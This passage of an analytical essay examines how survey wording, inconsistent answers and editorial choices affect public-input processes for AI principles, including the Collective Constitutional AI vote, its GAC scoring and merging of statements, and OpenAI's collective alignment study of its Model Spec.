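| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58.2% | 24.2% |

Each of these pairs differs in content as well as wording. One Goldman Sachs question asks which degrees are common among senior executives, and the other asks where the chief executive went to college. One of the app questions rules out exploiting the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. One reactor request involves ignoring alarms, and the other involves suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the paper acknowledges that others could disagree.

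The Goldman Sachs questions arguably differ most in meaning, yet they got the steadiest ratings, presumably because almost everyone finds both harmless.

The app and reactor pairs show two different kinds of instability. Between the two app questions, more than a fifth of raters changed their ratings by over 30 points, but the average moved by only about one point because the shifts mostly canceled out. On the reactor pair, the average fell by 15 points. A developer who only wants to know what the group thinks could accept the first kind, but someone who wants to say that a particular person endorsed a particular text should worry about both.

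Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated both versions of two harm prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points, but the change was statistically significant for only one of the two pairs. Two participants, about 13 percent, changed a rating by 15 points or more. These results are hard to reconcile, because such a large shift in the average would normally require many more people to change their ratings that much. With only 15 participants, the survey provides little evidence for or against a wording effect.

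The most striking figure from Ghafouri and colleagues is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. This has little to do with rewording, because they measured consistency across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. But prompts on one theme are not equally harmful. Someone who separates mild privacy questions from serious ones will have scattered ratings and may look inconsistent, while someone who gives 90 to anything that touches on privacy will look consistent. This may partly explain why the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

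To count the reversals, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority view. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't show how these counts produce 18.6 percent. Choosing annotators by any trait correlated with stricter ratings would reverse some close verdicts.

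### Inattention, noise or missing opinions

General carelessness is unlikely to explain the inconsistencies in people's ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently, and that they vary with the content and framing of the prompts. But careful people still have lapses. One PRISM participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper calls this a non-attitude, arguing that nobody could have a real preference about such an exchange, but a slip of the mouse would explain the scores about as well.

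The same doubt applies to the rest of the classification. Of the 44 cases in which someone gave different scores to an identical item, Ghafouri and colleagues labeled 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. They decided largely by asking whether they could imagine a reasonable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they labeled every inconsistency about a greeting a non-attitude. They acknowledge that these labels are interpretations, and that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are because they looked only at inconsistent cases.

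Another objection is that all this is noise, which a statistical model can account for by estimating each rater's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that a developer should discard a non-attitude but respond to a constructed preference by asking a better question. This seems right, since an estimate of reliability alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. They also argue that the errors are not symmetrical, because inconsistent raters are more lenient. That reply is weaker because it relies on the theme-based measure. They concede that it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters in this way improves a reward model.

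### Changed answers to unchanged questions

PluriHarms doesn't show how often people change their answers when the wording stays the same, because nobody in it rated the same prompt twice. The best evidence on this comes from studies of moral preferences about kidney transplants, which researchers ran to find out whether an AI system could learn such preferences from a survey people take only once.

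Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and their number of elderly dependents. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognize.

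On pairs where almost everyone agreed, people made their own usual choice at least 99 percent of the time, compared with 86 to 88 percent on the three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 people were consistent on every repeated pair.

Two answers from the same person conflict more often than these percentages suggest. Someone who picks patient A 86 percent of the time has a 24 percent chance (2 × 0.86 × 0.14) of giving different answers on two randomly chosen occasions. Some participants always gave the same answer and others chose each patient about equally often, and accounting for this variation lowers the average to about 20 percent. So if a developer asked people a hard moral question twice in the same words, about one in five might change their answer.

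Participants took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to be the reason. They were most inconsistent when their other choices implied that the two patients were nearly tied. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that people's choices are unstable when a decision is close.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants' answers to identical cases changed between 6 and 20 percent of the time on average, and more often on harder cases. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but dropped out earlier. Those who stayed may have been more conscientious than those who left, so the rates in the general public could be higher. Not all of the change was random. Some people came to rely on fewer features over the sessions, perhaps because they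 had settled on a principle or found a shortcut.

These results make the PluriHarms figures less alarming, because a good part of the apparent sensitivity to wording may just be people answering hard questions inconsistently. We can't subtract one rate from the other to find out how much, since the tasks use different scales. Inconsistency is a poor explanation for the 15-point drop on the reactor pair, though, because random variation would mostly cancel out in the average.

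### The missing option in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports on 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended, for example, to save younger people over older ones and, less strongly, women over men.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that visitors to the Moral Machine website had no way to say that a car should ignore features such as sex and age. They randomly gave people in the United States and Britain one of two versions of the question, and analyzed the answers of the 2,352 who passed the attention checks. One version offered only two options, killing men to save women or killing women to save men, and 87.7 percent chose to save the women.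 The other version added a third option, treating the lives of both equally, and 97.9 percent chose it. About 80 percent also chose equal treatment when the question was about children and elderly people.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third. An equally accurate third option would say that the car should "indiscriminately kill" children and elderly people, and fewer respondents would probably choose it. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had already tried a less flattering third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues noted that support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower on half of the questions in that study. With the new wording, 53.1 percent of respondents preferred to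 spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

The second study drew on a different pool of respondents, so some of that drop may reflect who answered. The loaded word can't explain most of Bigman and Gray's result, because 92.6 percent of respondents in the second study still wanted the car to ignore gender. In a third study, they asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road, and 89.9 percent chose the one that ignores age, gender and status.

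Awad and colleagues on the Moral Machine team analyzed their own unpublished data from 585,531 users. After making 13 decisions, these users could set a slider for each feature, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The most common setting for gender and fitness was equality, but for age users still favored the young. On social status, the same people had favored high-status characters in their decisions and then set the slider to treat everyone alike. The sliders are not neutral either, because each started at a position estimated from the user's earlier decisions. The pattern held when the team counted only the sliders that users had moved, although users may want their settings to match the choices they have just made.

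The two sides disagree less about gender than they first appear to, since both found that most people want equal treatment when they can ask for it. But on age, two reasonable methods lead to different rules for the car. The same problem can arise whenever a survey asks which of two model answers is better and the respondent thinks the difference between them shouldn't matter.

### Polls on AI policy

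In early April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69 percent were in favor. The question looks loaded because it first mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and quoted their fears of "profound risks". Later that month, YouGov ran a second poll that divided respondents into three groups. Support was 58 percent with no introduction, 61 percent with the case for a pause, and 60 percent with a statement from each side, so the introduction that made only the case for a pause made a difference of about three points at most.

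Nearly the same introduction produced 69 percent support in the first poll and 61 percent in the second. Most of the 11-point gap between the first poll and the plain version in the second therefore came from other differences between the polls, not from the wording. Another survey mentioned only "some" technology leaders, added the view of leaders who disagreed, and estimated support at 51 percent. The lower figure might be a wording effect, but we can't know because respondents weren't randomly assigned to different wordings.

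New information can change people's opinions on AI policy too. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. These respondents had learned something, or thought they had, so their changed answers don't violate description invariance. Still, organizers who introduce a public vote with a paragraph on the benefits of AI could influence the results in the same way.

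Some results barely depend on the wording. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) had people judge AI answers to political questions using five different statements about approval, fairness and bias. With every statement, liberals and conservatives both approved of the balanced answer, and each side preferred answers that leaned its way. However, the design made consistent results likely, because every participant saw all five statements together and could easily give them matching answers. A split ballot, where each participant sees only one of the wordings, would have been a harder test.

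Changing the format of a rating task has a moderate effect on the answers. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) re-analyzed 44,900 of people's labels for the same 3,000 tweets, collected under five versions of a labeling task. The share of tweets that people labeled as offensive or hateful varied across versions with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. When seven language models did the same task under 12 designs, their results varied by nearly six points, even though each model usually repeated its own labels when the design stayed the same. Consistent answers to one version of a question therefore don't guarantee similar answers to another.

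### What people take "AI" to mean

Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 50 percent were more concerned than excited, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. That year, the polling company Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and opinion was almost evenly split. Both results can be true, since someone may like a translation app and still worry about AI in general. The newsletter article *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes a follow-up in which 500 US adults answered one of these polls and then explained their answers. It concludes that respondents had different technologies in mind.

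FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a similar problem. Earlier research had convinced the institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, that the public has a poor grasp of what AI is. Before its main experiments, it therefore surveyed 250 people about how they define AI so that it could give everyone the same definition.

Pollsters could also use a different word for AI. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) tested whether the label changes what people think of an automated system. In one experiment, participants read about a system that either evaluated workers or assigned them work, and its name varied between groups. For evaluating workers, the average fairness rating was 3.74 for an "algorithm" and 3.15 for a "computer program". For assigning work, the program rated higher, at 5.91 to the algorithm's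 5.73. With only 41 to 47 people in each of these groups, these gaps could easily be due to chance. The task mattered far more than the label, with the algorithm scoring about two points higher for assigning work than for evaluating workers, and the program nearly three.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a survey that refers to "robots/AIs", "LLMs", "chatbots" or "AI" depending on the question. Because the term changes with the question, readers cannot separate the effects of the two. The paper argues that this variety makes its findings more robust, which would be true if each respondent had been given a randomly chosen term for the same question.

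### Agreeing with statements about AI

Surveys about AI often use the agree/disagree format, as public votes on principles do. In a 2023 survey by GovAI, an AI policy research organization, 92 percent of Europeans agreed that AI requires careful management. Few people would likely favor careless management, so the high figure is weak evidence of what respondents want done. Asking a random half of the sample whether people worry too much about managing AI would be more informative.

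Two polls on jobs allow a rough comparison of question formats. CBS News (2026) asked whether AI would increase, decrease or have no effect on the number of jobs in the United States, and 65 percent chose "decrease". In Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 69 percent of registered voters agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities. Another 11 percent had no opinion, a group the CBS figures do not include. Among voters with an opinion, 78 percent agreed, 13 points above the CBS figure. Acquiescence could explain the gap, but so could the five months between the polls, the difference between adults and registered voters, or the lack of a "no effect" option in the second poll.

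*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that acquiescence adds around 10 percent to agreement in surveys of people, although its own experiments are on language models. Neither the GovAI survey nor the two jobs polls gave half of their respondents the opposite statement, so they can't show whether that estimate holds for opinions about AI.

None of these studies tested the principles of a real model constitution. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their argument to the principles behind Constitutional AI, but their data are ratings of prompts and answers. If people judge principles as they judged the kidney cases, nearly everyone would vote the same way on an uncontroversial principle from one week to the next, while a contested one would gain some supporters and lose others even if its text stayed the same. Contested principles are also the ones where a change in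 wording that shifts support by a few points could reverse the majority.

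## How public votes were turned into training principles

Huang and colleagues documented their public constitution unusually well. They published the votes, a table of their edits and the final principles, so readers can follow individual sentences from the survey to the training run. Staff of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into technology, held the vote in 2023 and published the full paper in 2024.

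Participants voted on statements that moderators had already edited. They did not vote on any of the later versions.

### The statements people saw

The vote took place on Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on short statements written by other participants, and can add their own. They don't discuss the statements with each other, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the process as "minimally reflective".

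The 1,002 participants resembled US adults in age, gender, income and geography. All had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilot participants without that background sent in too much nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes divided by 1,002 participants is about 38. Dividing by the 1,127 statements gives about 34, so the published figure may be votes per statement. It may also come from a count of participants made before the researchers removed invalid ones.

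The organizers started the vote with 21 seed statements to show people what a suitable statement looked like. Seven were inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. The organizers thought the seeds were unlikely to have materially affected the result, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. However, at least nine of the 21 reappear, alone or merged with others, among the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*.

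One seed statement came from a principle already in Anthropic's constitution, which was to choose the response that is "least threatening or aggressive". The organizers reworded it as "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive". After people approved that statement, the researchers turned it back into the original principle, word for word.

Voters' approval of the organizers' seed statements was still real, because they could reject them. Several seeds are missing from the final list, including ones about obeying the user and supporting democracy. But when a seed overlapped with a participant's statement, the organizers sometimes kept their own wording. For example, they treated a participant's statement that AI should "help the human as much as they possibly can" as a duplicate of their seed about being as helpful to the user as possible, and kept the seed.

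The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions alone, using criteria set in advance, which left 275 statements. Besides duplicates and nonsense, the moderators removed statements they considered technically infeasible, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". A chatbot in 2023 could not report anything, but today's AI agents can send email, so the reason for removing that statement no longer fully applies.

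Where possible, the moderators reworded a statement instead of deleting it. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users". The new version is clearer but narrower, because the original could cover helping a user harass someone else. Presumably voters saw only the new version, so their endorsements apply to it.

### Which statements passed

The researchers chose among the 275 statements using group-aware consensus (GAC), a score meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. Polis first places each participant on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. K-means clustering then groups people who are close together on the map. Here it found two groups, with 708 and 386 people in the raw data.

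The GAC of a statement s is the product, across all groups g, of the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with it:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s)

With two groups, a statement's GAC is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 95 percent of the larger group and 30 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 72 percent of all participants agree, but its GAC is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. Because the formula counts only agreement, a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

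No particular score marks public approval, so the researchers based the cut-off on the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They counted 95 and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95 ideas. The lowest accepted score was 0.723. They wanted the documents to be similar in length and density because they knew that training worked with a constitution like Anthropic's. This is a sensible engineering reason, but it made the cut-off depend on the length of another document and on how two editors divided sentences into ideas.

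A small wording effect can move a statement across this threshold. If 86 percent of each group agree with a statement, its GAC is 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.740, and it passes. If a slightly different wording gets 81 percent in each group, the score is 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.656, and it fails. The statement would also fail if agreement fell to 81 percent in only one group, since 0.86 × 0.81 = 0.697. Five points is an ordinary wording effect, close to the median of four that Smith found for the spending questions in the General Social Survey.

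If the two groups agree at equal rates, a five-point drop in each group's agreement would remove any statement scoring between 0.723 and about 0.81. A five-point rise would admit any scoring between about 0.64 and 0.723, which includes the median score of 0.70. Statements with nearly unanimous support were safer. The highest score was 0.96, or about 98 percent agreement in each group, and that statement would pass even if a rewording lowered agreement by ten points.

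Sampling error causes the same kind of problem. If all 38,252 votes had been split evenly among the 275 surviving statements, each would have received about 139. At 85 percent agreement, the 95 percent margin of error would then be 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 139), or about six percentage points. The actual votes were probably spread less evenly, because fewer people were left to vote on statements submitted late.

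GAC multiplies two estimates, one for each group, and each uses only part of those votes. If 139 votes are split in proportion to group size, about 90 come from one group and 49 from the other, with margins of error of roughly 7 and 10 percentage points. A statement that exactly 85 percent of each group would support has a true GAC of 0.72, but its measured score could easily fall between 0.62 and 0.83. For statements near the cut-off, chance therefore mattered about as much as a moderate wording effect.

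Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, probably raised most scores. This matters less than it would if statements had to reach a fixed score, because the researchers accepted statements in order of score, and a boost shared by all of them leaves the order largely unchanged.

### Merging similar statements

Many of the selected statements overlapped. Constitutional AI draws principles at random during training, so an idea stated in five principles gets about five times the influence of an idea stated in one. The researchers didn't want an idea to count for more just because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions. Three of the researchers independently removed duplicates and combined similar statements, then settled their differences by consensus.

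One merged statement combined two earlier ones. The first was that AI should help with questions by "providing thoughtful and truthful answers", and the second was that it should help with information "in an honest manner". The merged version was that AI should help in "the most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner". Nobody had voted on this wording, and neither original contained the word "most".

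Other merges dropped part of what participants had written. One participant wanted AI to provide facts and "all possible solutions to questions", but the merged rule covered only facts and accuracy. Another wrote that AI should "show concern for all" and keep to facts, and the merge removed the concern. Three statements, one of which said only that AI should be kind, became a rule that it should be "kind, honest, objective and helpful", so a person who voted for kindness now counts as supporting four qualities. The merged rule also leaves the feedback model to decide which quality matters more when one answer is kinder and the other more honest, whereas separate rules would have been applied one at a time.

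The votes on the separate statements put limits on how many people approved of everything in a merged one. If a share a of people approve statement A and a share b approve statement B, the share who approve both lies in this range:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share approving both ≤ min(a, b)

Suppose 85 percent of voters approve each of two statements. The share who approve both can range from 70 percent, if different people withhold approval from each, to 85 percent, if the same people withhold it from both. The minimum falls to 55 percent with three such statements and 40 percent with four. The researchers merged four statements into a single rule about being unbiased and objective.

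In practice the share is probably often near the top of the range. The four statements about bias are close to synonyms, and few people would want AI to be "unbiased" but not "objective". The limits matter more when the original statements differ in meaning. Suppose 86 percent of each group approve A and 86 percent approve B, so that both pass with a GAC of 0.740. Between 72 and 86 percent of each group then approve both, and the merged statement's GAC could be as low as 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.518, well below the cut-off. Even that calculation assumes that people who approve two statements separately will approve the statement that combines them.

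There are too few published votes to determine the real overlap. The average participant voted on 38 of the 275 statements. If Polis had assigned statements at random, only about 19 of the 1,002 participants would have voted on both statements in any given pair, and two or three on all the statements in any given set of three. The true numbers are somewhat higher if a few people voted on far more statements than the rest.

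Missing votes are a common problem in Polis data because most people vote on only a small share of the statements. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) had to infer the missing votes with a statistical model for its experiments on choosing statements from Polis votes.

Merging didn't remove the arbitrary weights either. In the table of edits that Huang and colleagues published, 13 statements grouped under reliability, factuality and honesty became eight, while three about racism and sexism became one. The ratio between the two groups therefore rose from about four to one to eight to one. Other principles also cover discrimination and hatred, so this ratio doesn't describe the whole constitution, but it shows that merging changes the relative influence of ideas as well as saving space.

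Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their blog post about the project that keeping the duplicates might have "better preserved majority opinions", and that they are not sure they made the right choice.

One principle in the same table can't be traced to its sources because of a mistake. The principle is about accepting people of all races, ages and religions, but the source statements listed in its row are about asking users for clarification and were copied from the next row. The principle also cites three sources, while the row lists only two. People may well have approved three good statements on diversity, but the table doesn't show what they were.

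### From statements to instructions

The final step was to turn each statement into an instruction for choosing between two responses. The table compares six statements that people could vote on with the principles they ended up in, omitting each principle's opening words, "Choose the response that". Some wording changed during merging and some during this final step.

| Statement | Principle | What changed |
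|---|---|---|
| "AI should be respectful" | "is most respectful" | A standard to meet became a quantity to maximize |
| "The AI should never sexually harass users" | "is least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" | A ban on an act became a ranking by how users might see it |
| "AI should only be used as a tool for good" | "is most oriented towards the good" | A limit on what people do with AI became a quality of its answers |
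| Balance between "both sides of the political spectrum" | "reflects all sides of a situation" | A rule about politics became a rule about everything |
| AI should "have an option to ask" for clarification | "asks for additional clarification" | A permission became a preference |
| "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible" | "is as helpful to the user as possible" | Almost nothing |

To state the change from "respectful" to "most respectful" more exactly, let r(x) be how respectful an answer x is, and let t be the lowest level that a voter finds acceptable. The statement requires r(x) ≥ t. The principle tells the feedback model to pick whichever of two answers has the higher r(x), regardless of t. The last statement in the table did not change in this way because it already asked for a maximum.

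The superlatives have some justification, because the training method requires choosing between two answers, and a standard without one gives no guidance when both answers meet it or both fail. "Most respectful" is also only one of 75 principles, and others can conflict with it, such as the principle to choose the response that is "as truthful as possible".

Still, the format allowed a principle to include a ban as well as a ranking. For self-harm, the researchers asked for the response that most discourages it and added, "Do NOT choose responses that show users how to harm themselves." They did the same for advice on breaking the law. They could have written the rule on sexual harassment this way too, which would have been closer to the "never" that people voted for.

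They also considered inserting each statement, exactly as people had seen it, into a template for choosing the response "most consistent with statement X". They rejected this template because its style differed from that of a constitution they knew worked. It would still have compared two answers, so it wouldn't have fully restored the standard. But for any statement they left unmerged, anyone could have checked that the training rule contained the words people approved. The feedback model would also have had to interpret "respectful" from the same sentence the voters read.

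### What the safeguards can show

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting, merging and converting the statements all introduced "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning decisions that other careful researchers could have made differently. To limit the effect of these decisions, they used a numerical score to select statements, had several people edit independently and resolve disagreements by consensus, and changed the wording as little as they could.

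These are good defenses against one editor's carelessness or private agenda. Publishing the data and the table of edits was perhaps better, because it lets outsiders find errors like the mismatched row on diversity. But the editors' agreement that two sentences mean the same thing shows only that those three people read them alike, and all three worked on the same project and had read the same material. The spending questions in the General Social Survey suggest that even careful readers would struggle to guess which rewordings matter. The paper doesn't report how often the editors agreed before discussing their differences, which would at least show how hard the judgments were.

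Minimal editing has a similar weakness, because a small edit, such as replacing "never" with "least likely to", can have a large effect. The researchers suggest that future work check how much the result depends on choices like the cut-off. That would show which principles survive different reasonable editorial decisions, but finding out whether voters accept the new wording would take a second vote.

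Claims about the project are stronger than this evidence. In a December 2023 policy memo, Huang and colleagues say the method incorporates public input "directly" into AI models, and then mention that the submissions were "consolidated" into a constitution. The evidence supports only the claim that participants approved the statements from which researchers wrote the constitution. The difference hardly matters for a principle such as the one on helpfulness, but it could matter a good deal for the merged and converted principles, and the votes don't measure how much.

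### Whether later projects showed people the final text

Published accounts of later projects describe few chances for contributors to approve the final wording. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes how the organization reused Polis and GAC with several groups, including Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people returning to society after long prison terms. Members proposed principles and voted on each other's, but the account mentions no vote on the completed constitution.

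The system avoids one source of rewording because it doesn't retrain the model. Instead, the model drafts an answer to each question, checks the draft against the constitution and revises it. This procedure has no obvious need for the phrase "Choose the response that", so it could use statements exactly as people approved them. The project also found that people easily agree on ideas like "be respectful" but have much more trouble saying what those ideas require of an AI system, a problem that copying the statements exactly would not solve.

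Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, use language models for most of the editing. Part of their constitution comes from survey answers about how AI should behave. A model splits each answer into separate principles, an algorithm groups similar ones, and a model summarizes the five most central principles in each group. One person wrote, "Do not show me any vile or unethical responses." The model turned this request about the person's own conversations into a general rule that AI should not provide such responses.

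Bell and colleagues then score each general principle by how central it is among all the others, as a "soft proxy for consensus". Central principles resemble what many people wrote, which is some evidence of support, but nobody has agreed to them. They showed finished constitutions or single principles to 101 survey participants, who preferred the results to those of an earlier method. However, the people whose answers went into the constitution never saw the principles, and Bell and colleagues call for a step that would let those people ratify them.

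The developers of the Swiss language model Apertus came closer to a vote on the final text by starting with a charter and then surveying the public. *Apertus* (2025) describes a charter of 11 articles. The developers asked people whether they approved of each article, and used the full charter to score the model's answers. If respondents read the articles in full, their approval applies to the text used for scoring, with no merging or conversion in between. If they read summaries, the wording they approved again differs from the wording used. Either way, this approach gives the public less influence over what the charter covers, since people can only react to articles that somebody else has drafted.

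*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different division of work, though nobody has yet tried it with real people. Citizens would suggest provisions and challenge existing ones, while a committee of developers and randomly chosen citizens would write the text. Where a disagreement persisted, the committee would record the minority's version beside the main one, and the same people would draft both so that the minority's wasn't worse written. Citizens still wouldn't vote on the actual wording, but they could object to it, which participants in the 2023 vote had no chance to do.

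Checking text this closely takes time. Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50 that could handle 20 items per round. Even when every simulated citizen acted in good faith, an average of 465 items were still waiting after 100 rounds, and only 77 percent of the harmless proposals had entered the constitution. These numbers depend on the rates the researchers assumed, and a faster committee would have had a shorter queue.

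## Rules inferred from rankings and reasons

The people who voted in 2023 at least read an earlier version of what became a training principle. Another way to involve the public is to show people examples of AI behavior, record which ones they prefer and why, and work out a rule from their answers. Nobody votes on the rule, so its claim to public support depends on how well it was inferred from those answers.

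### How OpenAI compared people's choices with its rules

OpenAI took this approach in 2025 with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, but they were allowed to write in their native language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking, and scored criteria that a good answer might meet. They did not read the Model Spec.

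In *CoVal*, OpenAI's follow-up on the same participants (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the prompts came from a model rather than real users. The paper lists 12 principles from the Model Spec that served as starting points, including "Uphold fairness" and "Be empathetic". To get varied answers, the researchers had a model generate several views of the ideal answer and then write answers to match.

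To compare people's rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranked the same four answers according to the document. People agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. If agreement means putting a pair of answers in the same order, that is about five of the six possible pairs, compared with three by chance. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

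The 80 percent figure describes how one model applied the Model Spec, not how many people support it. That model had already learned from data on human preferences, which OpenAI thinks probably influenced its reading of the rules. It might have matched people's rankings fairly often without the document. OpenAI could measure how much the text contributes by having the same model rank the answers without it, but reports no such test.

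Weak evidence suggests that the text contributed less than the 80 percent figure implies. Hitzig and colleagues scored the original answers against criteria that participants had rated, and often written, for each prompt. The resulting ranking matched the crowd's on 61 percent of pairs. It would be odd if a company's general rulebook captured people's preferences better than their own criteria for the specific prompt. But the two figures may not be strictly comparable, and adding up checklist scores is a cruder method than having a reasoning model compare whole answers.

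The ranker also had to interpret vague rules. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 tells the model to "generally fulfill requests to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". In one example, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, and the approved answer makes the case while noting that his regime killed millions. The rule alone doesn't settle whether that answer should rank above one without the caveat.

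OpenAI misquotes this rule when using it to show that a statement can have several readings. Its version omits "to present perspectives" and has "requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" being fulfilled, so the rule sounds as if it is about who is asking. Even people who know a document well can change what a rule seems to mean when they restate it.

### From disagreements to new rules

OpenAI used two methods to turn the biggest gaps between people and the ranker into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the automated loop, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, drafted changes, and used the ranker to test which drafts brought its rankings closer to people's. In the researcher-led loop, a researcher read what people had written and drafted the changes. A reasoning model then judged whether people's explanations supported, contradicted or did not address the intent behind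 each change.

The researcher noticed things that the automated loop missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read a million people's explanations, so the loop that relies on a researcher would be hard to expand.

Neither loop tests whether people would accept the wording of a rule. The automated loop selects text that makes the ranker rank answers the way people do. OpenAI warns that the results can change with the model used. The researcher-led loop relies on comments that people wrote about four particular answers before anyone had drafted a rule.

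OpenAI distinguishes between clarifications and changes of principle. In a clarification, people want behavior that already fits the Model Spec's principles, but the text allowed another reading. In a change of principle, the behavior they want doesn't fit those principles. OpenAI was less likely to adopt changes to high-authority rules, especially those that users and developers can't override.

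One adopted change shows how hard it can be to tell clarifications from changes of principle. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the study, gives both versions. The old version allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. The new version keeps that condition but allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, and mentions politicians, parties and campaigns as possible subjects.

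If "general" always described the audience, the new text only spells out the old rule. But a reader could have taken "general" to describe the topic, which would allow an essay on taxes but not a leaflet for a named candidate. On that reading, the new text permits something the old one did not. OpenAI's staff could say which meaning they intended, but participants had seen neither version.

OpenAI also turned down two proposals that many participants supported, according to OwnYourAI and to LLMBase's news article *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). The first was to let the model write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. The second was to allow erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle but put this off until it had done more work on safeguards.

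There was a reasonable case for overruling participants here. They judged single answers, and someone who likes a well-aimed campaign message may not have considered the effect of a model writing ten million of them. But the same objection applies to the proposals OpenAI adopted, because participants had no more opportunity to think about the wider effects of those.

OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask participants about the final proposals, though doing so was probably feasible. In earlier pilots described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behavior. In the follow-up by Hitzig and colleagues, 685 participants from the 2025 study returned to rank more answers.

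OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 covers indirect expressions of suicidal intent and allows the model to criticize pseudoscience. Both passages match gaps that the study found, though this doesn't prove that the study led to them.

### Several rules can fit the same choices

Suppose a person compares two answers to each of three requests, and a developer tries to work out what rule the person is following.

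| Request | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should I quit my job to become a musician? | Lays out the risks and rewards | Advises against it |
| Should euthanasia be legal? | Gives the main arguments for and against | Argues for legalization |
| Which of these two names is better for my baby? | Describes the appeal of each | Picks one |

The rules "AI should leave decisions to the user" and "AI should present more than one side" both fit all three choices. Suppose a user has decided to quit a job and asks for a resignation letter. One answer provides only the letter, and the other makes the case for staying before providing it. The first rule favors the letter alone, while the second favors the other answer. The developer can't tell from the three choices which answer the person who made them would prefer.

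Collecting more rankings is of limited help in distinguishing between rules that usually agree. If two rules disagree on only 5 percent of comparisons, their accuracy in predicting people's choices can differ by at most five percentage points. If people side with one rule in 60 percent of those cases and with the other in 40 percent, the difference is just one point (0.05 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.01). Yet those few cases may be the ones where the choice of rule matters most. Adding participants won't reveal the disagreement if none of the prompts brings it out.

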